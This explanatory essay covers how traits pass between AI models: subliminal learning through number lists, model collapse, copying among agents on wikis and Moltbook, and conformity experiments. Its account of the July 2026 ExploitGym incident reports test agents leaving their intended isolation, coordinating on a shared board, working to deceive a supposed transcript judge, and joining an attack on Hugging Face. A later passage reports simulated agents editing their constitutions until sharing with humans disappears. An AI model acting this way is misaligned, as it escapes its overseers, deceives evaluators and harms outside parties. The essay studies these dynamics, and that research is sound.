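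Transfer also depended on using the same instruction in training and testing. Students trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test included that instruction, but in only 12.9% when it didn't, close to the original model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the add-on only where the model read the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

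The criticism applies to Cloud and colleagues' results with public models, which they trained with LoRA at rank 8. It may not apply to their stronger results with GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works, as Nief and colleagues acknowledge. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small networks that do not process language, where one step of plain gradient descent was enough. The theorem does not depend on LoRA either.

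Feng and colleagues then disputed that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases. Low ranks need larger training steps, so they tuned the step size separately for each rank. With this change, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Students trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% under full fine-tuning. These figures are best cases because Feng and colleagues chose the step size that produced the most transfer, but they did so for every rank.

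Feng and colleagues suggest that LoRA acts as regularization, meaning anything that restricts how freely training can change a model. A student with few ways to change may find it easier to adopt one general shift, such as a liking for cats, than to memorise thousands of digits. If so, other restrictions should have the same effect, and they did. At rank 256, students trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference until training included a penalty on large changes to the weights. More distinct examples also helped, but repeating the same ones did not. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2.

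Other experiments found transfer without LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and the simplest training algorithm, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model. Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is therefore too strong, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce and many developers use LoRA. Nief and colleagues' finding about matching instructions has held up better.

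### Related traits and later generations

A student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for colours, animals or cities, 30 of each, and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each possible answer. For a teacher with trait z and an answer z′, their measure is

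SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log(probability of z′ after training / probability before)

In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. It was usually a closely related answer, such as green when the teacher favoured emerald. A student of a teacher that favoured vermilion became about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer red, about 500 times as likely to answer scarlet, and only 1.2 times as likely to answer vermilion. Measuring gains as ratios favours answers that were very rare at first, but Zhao and Zhong found a similar pattern when they ranked answers by final probability.

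The shades of red rose together early in training and separated later. Some teachers favoured two colours at once. One colour rose above the control and the other fell below it in 58% of pairs with opposed effects on the teacher's activations, compared with 22% of pairs with similar effects.

When a student model acquires a trait close to its teacher's instead of the same one, the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and such changes have a direction. Testing only for the teacher's trait can make it look as if nothing passed when a neighbouring trait did. If values behave like colours, a teacher with an unusual value might produce students with a similar but more common one. However, Zhao and Zhong did not test values, and each of their students shared a base model with its teacher.

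Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, while the original Qwen model mentioned them in none of 300. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, the share of the previous generation's rate that survived each step rose from about 86% to 93%, so the preference declined more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. Ten generations are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear. One might expect it to, given a theorem that chains of learners drift towards the assumptions each learner starts with.

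These three lineages were favourable cases. Eight teachers whose training differed only in random choices all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some kept writing words. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages for their high pass rates. In another lineage, the teacher wrote mostly text, so few of its answers survived the filter, and the preference did not pass on.

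The trait also persisted in students that no longer showed it. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl-loving teachers. Adding a student's difference to the original model's activations made that model mention owls, even without the instruction. A behavioural test can therefore miss an inherited trait that would appear in a different context.

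### Model collapse and minority values

The same kind of chain can lose information that earlier generations learned. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeated training on generated data can narrow the range of a model's outputs, an effect known as model collapse. Rare cases are the most vulnerable to drift, because a small sample may leave them out by chance.

Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 expresses a minority value, and that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. A generated training set of 1,000 documents then has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of the value. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the value has about an 84% chance of disappearing by the tenth generation. A set of a million documents would contain around 1,000 examples, and chance alone would take far longer to remove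 them. With large datasets, the greater danger is a consistent bias against rare values. Before training, Zhao and Zhong's Qwen model gave blue 88.5% of the probability among 30 possible favourite colours. A student model trained only on such answers would get few examples of the other 29.

Later work, including a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that pairing generated data with real data can avoid collapse. A simple model of random sampling illustrates why keeping the original data helps. Let p be the share of documents that express a value, and let p(1 − p) measure diversity. If each generation replaces the whole dataset of n documents, expected diversity shrinks toward zero, losing a fraction 1/n each time. If developers instead add each generated set to a growing pool and train on all of it, adding the kth set removes only a fraction 1/(nk²). These losses total less than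 0.65/n over any number of generations, which is less than the loss from a single generation of replacement.

For minority values, preserving the original human record matters more than producing varied synthetic text later, because a model cannot generate examples of a value that has disappeared from its training data. Preservation is not enough, though, because every model may give the majority's answer even when the minority value remains in the training data. A filter that removes unusual documents as low quality would also cause minority values to be lost. Developers must also be able to recognise original human text to preserve it, which becomes harder as models write more of the web.

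### A channel without a close human parallel

People also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach them. A child can pick up a parent's prejudice from a tone of voice or a habit of crossing the street, but the child perceives behavior that expresses the prejudice, and a close observer could point to it. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a preference for owls from another model's lists of numbers, even though the numbers have no meaning related to owls. The effect depends heavily on how similar the two models' weights are. People with similar upbringings also understand each other's hints more easily, but they still rely on what the hints mean.

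Reading the message is therefore a poor safeguard. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control teacher's, where 0.50 is guessing. Counting how often each number appears can sometimes work better. In three versions of Pythia, artificial lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, in random order, retained 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal in those models was in the frequencies. In OLMo, such lists retained only 5% to 36%. Even where frequencies matter, an inspector needs thousands of lists and a comparable set from a teacher without the trait, because no single list reveals anything.

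The risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on text from another model with the same base, which is convenient and common. To judge what the new model may have inherited, the company needs to know which model wrote the training data, what instructions and fine-tuning that model had, and whether the two share a base, none of which appears in the data.

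## Vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission

A model that supplies its successor's training text resembles a parent, but people don't learn only from their parents. Cultural evolution theory classifies transmission by the relation between the learner and the source. Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, as when a child picks up her mother's accent. It is oblique when they learn from other members of an older generation, as when an apprentice learns carpentry from a neighbour. It is horizontal when they learn from their own generation, as when a teenager starts smoking because his friends do. According to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, the terms come from epidemiology, where they describe how diseases spread.

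Parents pass traits only to their own children, so vertical transmission should preserve old traits and slow the spread of new ones. Horizontal transmission can happen many times within a generation, so it should spread new traits fast, including traits that harm the people who adopt them.

Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, found that children learn mostly from their parents until about the age of four, from other children until about twelve, and increasingly from unrelated or more distantly related adults after that. As predicted, the Tsimane' of Bolivia learned about the market economy from relatives of their own generation, while grandparents passed on oral traditions and skills that are dying out.

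However, the evidence depends on whom researchers ask. When asked how they had learned to hunt with spears, 80% of 50 Chabu men in Ethiopia mentioned their fathers, but only 14% of 28 adolescent boys did. The men may have been describing who is supposed to teach hunting rather than who had taught them. Stability is also weak evidence of vertical transmission because, as Hewlett and colleagues point out, a trait can last just as well when many members of a group teach it to each child.

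### The three routes among AI systems

Among AI systems, transmission is vertical when a model supplies training data, judgements or written principles for its successor. It is oblique when a model learns from texts by earlier models outside its own lineage, such as another company's chatbot answers found on the web. It is horizontal when agents running at the same time exchange messages and files.

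The biological labels fit some cases badly. A model may have several teachers, and can be its own teacher when it grades its own answers and then trains on the grades.

Whether transmission is vertical, oblique or horizontal can also depend on the trait. If an agent reads a note that another agent on the same model wrote an hour earlier, the two are peers for traits carried in their weights, but the writer is the reader's parent for any rule in the note.

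*GlossoGen* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of inheritance. Agents worked together for 14 rounds and developed their own language, and then a new agent replaced one of them. Newcomers performed better when they could read more of the earlier exchanges. Results varied widely, which suggests that some languages were easier to pass on than others.

Such inheritance through old texts could sustain a tradition even if no model trained its successor. In a simulation of human language evolution, Gong (2010) found that oblique transmission helped keep a language intelligible within and between generations. Horizontal and oblique transmission were more necessary than vertical transmission. For AI systems, oblique transmission probably favours traits that are visible in the text, because the hidden signals in subliminal learning pass much more easily between models with a common base.

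### How fast each route changes a population

The simplest model of vertical transmission gives each learner one parent. Let p be the share of the population that has a trait. Let b1 be the chance that the offspring of a holder has it, and b0 the chance that the offspring of a non-holder does, perhaps because it discovers the trait independently. In the next generation, the share is:

p′ = b1·p + b0(1 − p)

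The share stops changing when it reaches b0/(1 − b1 + b0). For example, if b1 is 0.98 and b0 is 0.01, the trait settles at one third of the population, whatever share had it at the start. The change is slow because each generation closes only 3% of the remaining gap. If everyone had the trait at the start, 82% would still have it after ten generations, and the share would take about 23 generations to fall halfway to one third.

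For horizontal transmission, suppose that in each round every agent meets one other agent at random. An agent without the trait adopts it with probability f if the other agent has it. Since a share 1 − p lacks the trait and a share p of their meetings are with holders:

p′ = p + f·p(1 − p)

If f is 1, the share without the trait is squared every round. As an illustration, a trait that starts at 1% exceeds 99% after nine rounds. If f is 0.1, the same rise takes roughly 90 rounds. The formula assumes that holders never give the trait up. If they dropped it after meeting non-holders as readily as non-holders adopted it, the gains and losses would cancel.

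Horizontal transmission is faster in practice because people have only two parents but many peers, whom they meet again and again. Learning from a peer is not faster in itself. *Model 6*, an online tutorial, simulates children with two parents. If only one parent has the trait, the child adopts it with probability 1/2 + s/2, where s measures the bias in its favour. Adding up the possible couples gives p′ = p + s·p(1 − p), which is the horizontal formula with s in place of f. When learners in the tutorial observe five peers and may adopt a trait that any one of them has, a rare trait spreads almost five times as fast as with one peer.

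The two routes can also work against each other. In the tutorial's illustrative example, parents discourage smoking, so a child with one smoking parent has only a 40% chance of starting. Later, a non-smoker who sees at least one smoker among five peers has a 10% chance of starting. In a tenth of couples, the partners are chosen to be alike. With these numbers, smoking would spread from 1% and settle at about 61% despite the parents' influence.

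Even a little horizontal transmission can change the outcome of vertical transmission. In the earlier illustration, the trait settled at one third, but it settles at about 83% if each new generation also has one round of horizontal contact with f at 0.1. A developer who tested only what models inherit from their predecessors would badly underestimate how common the trait becomes.

The speed at which a value changes also depends on the length of a generation. At 25 years per generation, 23 human generations take almost 600 years. A developer that replaced its model twice a year would produce 23 generations in less than 12 years. Vertical transmission may therefore conserve a value well from one model to the next and still let it change quickly by human standards.

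### Constitutions and AI judges

Developers can pass values to a new model through written principles, often called a constitution. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles and was then trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of which answer was less harmful. Developers still use the approach. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank answers, and that this material can be used to train later versions.

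This method transmits both a text, which lasts until someone edits it, and an interpretation, which depends on the model that judges the answers. The wording of a principle such as "be candid" could stay the same while successive judges rewarded blunter and blunter answers. Developers could detect this by having judges from several generations compare the same pairs of answers.

Without a written text, vertical transmission can lose traits quickly. In Vo and colleagues' chain of owl-loving models, the trait weakened by roughly a tenth per generation after the first. At that rate, a trait with no other source would lose half its strength in about seven generations. A constitution should slow the loss because every generation can refer back to the same document, but neither the owl experiment nor the original Constitutional AI work measured this.

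A document preserves values less well if its readers may rewrite it. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated an economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley and trade with one another to make beer. They send some of the beer to humans and invest the rest in expanding their farms. Each agent has a constitution of a few short principles, which a language model reads before every decision. Under the simplest version, the agent should give humans at least half of its beer and avoid rotten seeds. After each round, the agent revises its constitution based on the results.

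In these simulations, generosity towards humans soon disappeared. Revisions aimed at better performance can weaken a principle about sharing, merge it with a goal of growth, or replace it with practical advice. Selection also reduced generosity, because agents that gave away less beer could take over more farms. Sharing lasted longer under constitutions that also required agents to refuse to trade with selfish partners, but it eventually collapsed. The longest-lasting version tested enforced sharing only when its supporters were a large majority.

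The simulations show that vertical transmission need not be conservative if agents can edit what they inherit and benefit from editing it. They do not measure how much revision alone contributed, because revision and selection acted together.

### OpenAI's agents and the message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nearly all of those involved ran on the same internal research model.

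The main public account of how the agents influenced one another is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so they could sometimes tell copying from independent invention.

Personal mailboxes are a good example. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main list of messages had become too long. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent inspected it and decided to adopt what it called a new convention. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. From the messages alone, all four mailboxes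 could have looked like the spread of a single invention.

Agents also passed on a mistaken interpretation of their task. They had worked out the secret codes that the tasks required as proof of success. But after reading a research paper about ExploitGym, they believed that an automated judge would check their transcripts and reject codes obtained in an unintended way. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive this judge, although OpenAI had not set up any such check and they could have just submitted the codes.

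The agent that founded the board passed this belief to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer a file of notes and warned it that the judge was strict. The newcomer treated the founder as its predecessor and relied on the notes for at least one point instead of rechecking it. It later assigned work to many other agents. The timing made this horizontal transmission, because both agents were running at once, but it worked much like inheritance from a parent. Some agents could also have drawn the same mistaken conclusion from the paper, without learning it from a message.

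The belief made a harmful practice easier to accept. Some agents asked others to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success but give the group information. They argued that agents who had already seen their codes had nothing to lose, since the judge would fail them anyway. One hesitant agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Several volunteers ended or crashed their own runs. The practice spread even though it harmed the agents that adopted it, as the theory predicts for some horizontally transmitted traits.

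The attack itself spread within hours. On 11 July, after one agent reported that it had gained access to some of Hugging Face's data, participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. This speed fits the prediction, but the random-meeting formula describes the process poorly. A message board lets hundreds of agents read the same announcement at once, so a plan can spread fast even when few agents have adopted it.

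A shared disposition probably helped as well. When an AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the judge or gaining access to it, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Most of these agents therefore joined because the plan served a goal they already had. Almost all the agents also ran on the same model, and a researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some settings. The messages gave agents a plan and reasons to follow it, but there was no comparable group without messages, so it is unclear whether the messages changed any agent's values.

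Chassang suggests that the units copied in the incident were ideas, as in Dawkins's account of memes, rather than whole agents. The agents sent messages that persuaded other agents already running, and did not use what they gained to create copies of themselves.

Restraint could pass between agents in the same way. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request data access. Another objected that this would be manipulative contact with an outsider, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such cases were rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their reservations seldom changed what they did.

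The incident also helps to separate traits in the weights from traits in the context. On 6 July, OpenAI erased the messages on an earlier board by replacing the software store. Two days later, agents started new boards without old messages to imitate. Researchers told METR that these models had been creating improvised boards since at least May, so the habit probably came from their weights. By contrast, a method for signing messages spread through the text. Agents introduced it on 13 July to prevent impersonation, and a later group that found the board adopted the method. This was oblique transmission, and erasing the messages before the later group arrived would probably have prevented it.

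An important weakness of METR's account is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. Some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The timing of individual messages is more reliable than the classifications of motives, although METR had to reconstruct many of the times.

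### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and offers a much larger setting for horizontal transmission. Agents post, comment and vote, following their human owners' instructions and drawing on what they have read. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, up to 6 October 2026.

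Traits have many opportunities to spread on the site, but most are brief. A ten-hour-old post attracts comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Conversations also tend to be shallow. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three steps, and larger discussions became wider instead of deeper.

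This pattern favours wide transmission from a single post over long chains from agent to agent. A value that depended on replies could usually spread only a few steps, unless a message led its readers to repost it elsewhere. But the finding about reply chains covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments. Discussions at least that large make up 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments, so the most influential conversations may follow a different pattern.

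De Marzo and colleagues measured activity on Moltbook, but did not measure whether agents adopted values. An approving comment does not show that an agent has adopted the value. To estimate f for a value on Moltbook, researchers would have to test agents before and after they read a post, and compare them with similar agents that did not read it.

Human owners make such estimates harder still. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of agents with no human users involved, but the security firm Wiz found that the site could not verify whether accounts were autonomous. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If one owner adds the same instruction to 88 agents, a value can appear in all of them on the same day even though no agent learned it from another.

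## Copying in proportion and copying the majority

An agent that opens a message board or a shared page sees many other agents' choices at once, and those choices often conflict. How a trait spreads then depends on how the agent's chance of adopting it changes with the share of visible choices that reflect it.

Under unbiased copying, a newcomer adopts a format with a probability equal to that format's share of the messages it sees. If 60% of those messages use one date format, the newcomer uses it with probability 0.6, as though it had picked one message at random and copied it. Conformity here means adopting the majority's format with a probability greater than 0.6. Unbiased copiers also use the majority's format most of the time, so an agent that usually does so is not necessarily a conformist.

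The standard equation for conformity follows from a simple case in which each learner observes three random members of the population. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two of them have a trait, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one has it, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. Let p be the trait's share of the population. Averaging over all possible trios gives its expected share in the next round:

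p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D is the strength of conformity. At 0, copying is unbiased, and at 1, learners always follow the majority of the three. The factor 2p − 1 is positive for a majority trait and negative for a minority trait, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. If D is 0.3, for example, a 60% majority grows to 61.4% in one round and passes 90% in the thirteenth. Conformity also hinders useful new traits, because every new trait starts out rare.

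### Drift and the neutral model

Unbiased copying leaves a trait's share unchanged on average, but the share still varies by chance. If N agents copy independently, the typical random change in one round is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 5 percentage points for a 60% majority among 100 agents. That is more than three times the 1.4 points that conformity added in the illustration, so it would be hard to tell from a single round how the agents copy. The two effects are equal in a group of about 1,160. Conformity becomes easier to detect over many rounds because it always shifts the share in the same direction.

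If nobody invents anything, chance eventually leaves only one variant, and each variant's probability of being the one left equals its starting share. The neutral model adds new variants by having each learner invent one with a small probability, ε, and otherwise copy a random visible example. "Neutral" means that no variant is more useful, better liked or easier to learn than another. The model produces a few very common variants and many rare ones, and which variants are common keeps changing. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) cites research showing that the model reproduces these patterns in baby names, pottery decorations and pop songs.

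A good fit does not prove that people copied neutrally, because other processes can produce the same lopsided distribution. Nettle's simulated singers posed a similar problem. Better evidence would include what each learner could see before choosing, but records of human behaviour almost never contain this information.

### The wiki study

AI agents left a record of this kind on a few small German wikis between 24 May and 22 June 2026. OpenAI was testing each agent on a timed series of five or six similar questions, which required numbers from public statistics websites. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were destroyed when the test ended. They discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside the sandboxes, and left questions and answers there for other agents with the same task, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Four independent researchers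 published the complete record in September, including pages that a moderator had deleted.

The wikis had no index, and a newcomer could look only at the page it was editing and a list of recent edits, which De Marzo and colleagues call the feed. This let the researchers reconstruct what each agent could see when it wrote. They studied the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test task. They left out nearly 1,900 others, many of which belonged to a swarm of agents that only posted links, but including them did not change the conclusions. The typical username was active for about two hours, so any tradition had to be passed on through the text.

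Every newcomer chose a page, a username and wording. For each choice, De Marzo and colleagues measured how closely the probability of picking an option matched its visible share. A slope of 1 means that newcomers picked options in exact proportion to their visible share, and a slope of 0 means that the share made no difference.

For pages, the slope was 0.87. A page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines of the feed attracted about a fifth of the agents that added to an existing page. Recent visibility mattered more than accumulated popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten lines in the feed was eight times as likely to be chosen next as a page with one. Among pages with similar visibility, the chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few past writers, then stayed flat up to fifty.

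These results may overstate copying. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time, so a busy page was often about the newcomer's own task. An agent that searched the feed for its task and ignored everything else would produce a similar pattern.

The agents could choose any username, and they built their names from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". Their 4,128 name pieces included only 256 different ones. A newcomer's chance of using a piece such as "Scout" was close to its share among the last 30 names. This match alone would be weak evidence of copying, because a model that consistently favoured the word "Agent" would keep its share high without copying. But in that case the last 30 names and the 30 before them would predict a newcomer's name equally well. When De Marzo and colleagues entered both sets in one statistical model, the recent names had a weight of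 0.83 and the older ones 0.19, which points to copying. Fashions also changed quickly, with "Watcher" common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June. Some pieces had another source, such as "OECD", also common on 20 June, which was the name of an organisation whose statistics some tasks required.

The study tracked 17 wording conventions, each with two competing forms. Two were names that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question of a task. Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", and eight were habits of style, such as "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed". An agent's first use of a convention followed the forms already on the page with a slope of 0.94 for coined names, 0.86 for habits of style and 0.79 for near-synonyms.

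In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page had one form and most recent uses across the wiki had the other. The agent followed the page 72% of the time. When an agent's own previous form differed from the page's majority, the agent switched to the page's form in 77% of cases for near-synonyms and in about half for the other two classes.

The coined names are the best evidence of copying, because an agent could hardly have learned them elsewhere. Number formats are weaker evidence, because agents on the same page often took figures from the same website and may have copied the site's use of commas rather than each other's.

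### How well the copying models fit

De Marzo and colleagues then simulated each choice. In the page model, a newcomer opens a new page with probability 0.26, the observed rate, and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100 in the feed. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages have at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% in the record, and 0.5% have at least forty, compared with 0.7%. Agents concentrate on a few pages in the model because writing on a page returns it to the top of the feed, where the next agent is likely to see it.

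The username model is the neutral model with ε set to 7%. It produces 252 different name pieces, the most common of which is used 477 times, compared with 256 and 432 in the record. De Marzo and colleagues chose 7% to fit those two numbers, so the matches are not independent tests of the model. The model also reproduces the rest of the distribution, which is a better test.

The wording model simulates agents that land on pages and copy the forms there. Like the record, it produces pages that are each fairly consistent but differ from one another. The probability that two uses of a convention matched was higher on the same page than on different pages, by 0.19 in the record and 0.15 in the model. The paper describes its models as having one free parameter each, but this one has two for every convention.

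The paper cautions that its data show what was visible to an agent but not what the agent read, so its results concern exposure, not attention. It also notes that an agent could change its username during a test and so be counted as more than one agent. The paper argues that renaming can only weaken the measured copying. However, renaming could also inflate it, because an agent that renamed itself and kept its own wording on the same page would look like a newcomer that had copied the page.

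### Habits and first movers

Agents sometimes used a form that was nowhere in view. When a page contained only "#4", 5% still wrote "R4", and when it contained only "confirmed", 14% still wrote "CONFIRMED". De Marzo and colleagues interpret this as the model's own habit and include it in their rule for wording:

P(A) = mA + (1 − mA − mB)r

Here r is the visible share of form A. An agent writes A out of habit with probability mA and B out of habit with probability mB. Otherwise it copies a randomly chosen visible example. On average, mA + mB was 0.09 for coined names, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits of style.

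The rule implies a slope of 1 − mA − mB, or 0.91, 0.77 and 0.72 for the three classes. The measured slopes for the first two, 0.94 and 0.79, are close to these values, but the measured slope for habits of style, 0.86, is well above 0.72. The slopes and the habit terms were estimated from somewhat different sets of uses, which may account for the gap.

Suppose that every agent sees a fair sample of a mixed population, and that each round of writing replaces the last. The average share of A in the next round is then mA + (1 − mA − mB)r. It stops changing when this equals r, which gives a long-run mean share of:

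r* = mA/(mA + mB)

If mA is 0.06 and mB is 0.03, A's average share settles at two thirds, whatever its starting share. Habit terms of 0.20 and 0.10 lead to the same share, but much sooner. Each round preserves a fraction 1 − mA − mB of the distance between the current share and the long-run one. After ten rounds, about 39% of the initial distance remains if the habit terms add up to 0.09, but only 4% if they add up to 0.28.

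The first writers have a more lasting influence on a wiki page, because old entries stay visible beside new ones. Suppose every writer sees all earlier uses on a page and follows the rule. After 100 uses, with a total habit of 0.09, the expected share of A is 68 percentage points higher if the first writer used A than if it used B. With a total habit of 0.28, the difference is 30 points. Without any habits, nobody writes a form that isn't already on the page, so every later writer uses the first writer's form and r* is undefined.

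A newly coined term or procedure is therefore easier to introduce than a change to the model's default behavior. De Marzo and colleagues consider this their most serious finding for safety. Anyone who writes early on a page that later agents will read can set those agents' conventions without access to the models or their instructions.

### Majority-following in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have found stronger majority-following. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, later published in *Science Advances*, repeatedly showed one agent a list of all the others' opinions and asked it to choose between two arbitrary options. Let m be the majority's lead, so that a 60–40 split gives 0.2. The probability of choosing the first option approximately followed

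P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The authors call β the majority force. If β is 0, agents choose at random. If it is 1, they copy roughly in proportion when opinion is nearly evenly split, and above 1, they exaggerate a small lead. The table compares the copying rules with values chosen for illustration.

| Visible share of the trait | Unbiased copying | Wiki rule, mA = mB = 0.045 | Conformity, D = 0.3 | Majority force, β = 2 |
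|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 83% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

A group reaches full agreement quickly when β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of its size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents. In 20 simulations with 50 agents each, groups on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always agreed within ten updates per agent, and groups on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β fell as groups grew, which limited agreement to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits are out of date, but later experiments found the same S-shaped curve in newer models.

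One of these is by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social, such as gun ownership as a right against gun control. Because models have preferences on such questions, the formula gains a bias term, h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is greater than 1 and h is small enough, a majority for either opinion can persist, even the opinion that members are less likely to choose when the others are evenly divided. The limit on h is √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·arctanh √(1 − 1/β), or about 0.27 when β is 2. For example, an agent with a β of 2 and an h of 0.2 chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided. But if a group of such agents starts with a large majority for the other opinion, it can settle with about 94% of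 its members supporting that opinion.

Gemma 3 27B behaved this way on one pair. Groups of 50 agents always moved towards "gender self-identification" from an even split, but when 90% started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended with that option. The same model always returned to renewables when the pair was renewable energy and fossil fuels. More than 60% of the pairs fell within the range where Gemma groups could stay stuck on the option they did not prefer. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

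When the experimenters added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a Gemma group of 50, the group switched sides on the gender question and stayed locked in after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Under the wiki rule, a temporary push always fades unless the habits are zero, because each pair of habits has one long-run average.

### Conventions formed through rewards

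Agents can also agree without seeing a majority. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Each agent in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions but did not know they belonged to a larger group. For three of the four models tested, the whole group used the same letter by the fifteenth round.

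These agents responded to success and failure rather than simply copying in proportion to what they remembered. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Small asymmetries in these reactions then led the group to prefer one letter. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B first chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which was not a statistically significant preference. By the third interaction they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups usually settled on it.

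Between 2% and 67% of a group's agents had to be committed to an alternative letter to replace the established one, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Ashery and colleagues also saw one model's groups abandon the weaker letter without any committed agents. A single tipping point for AI systems is therefore unlikely.

Luck matters less in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the same game with pairs of loaded words, using choice probabilities they had extracted from four models. In small groups, early accidents could decide which word won, as expected under drift. In larger groups, the same word won every time the group reached agreement. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

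Groups did not always settle on the word that single agents preferred. Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay" on their own, but tended to settle on "gay" in groups of six or more. Flint and colleagues call such reversals collective misalignment, by which they mean a difference between individuals and groups, not a conflict with human values.

### Tests modelled on Asch

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated it. Recent experiments put models in a similar position.

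Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six current models fill in a blank in ten sentences. They first ran each model 100 times on its own to see which words it used. They then offered it a choice between words and told it that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often. With ten invented participants, that word's share rose by 49 percentage points if the model already used it, by 30 if it was a new word with nearly the same meaning as the model's most frequent word, and by 24 if its meaning was partly similar. For words with a very different meaning, the average shift was zero.

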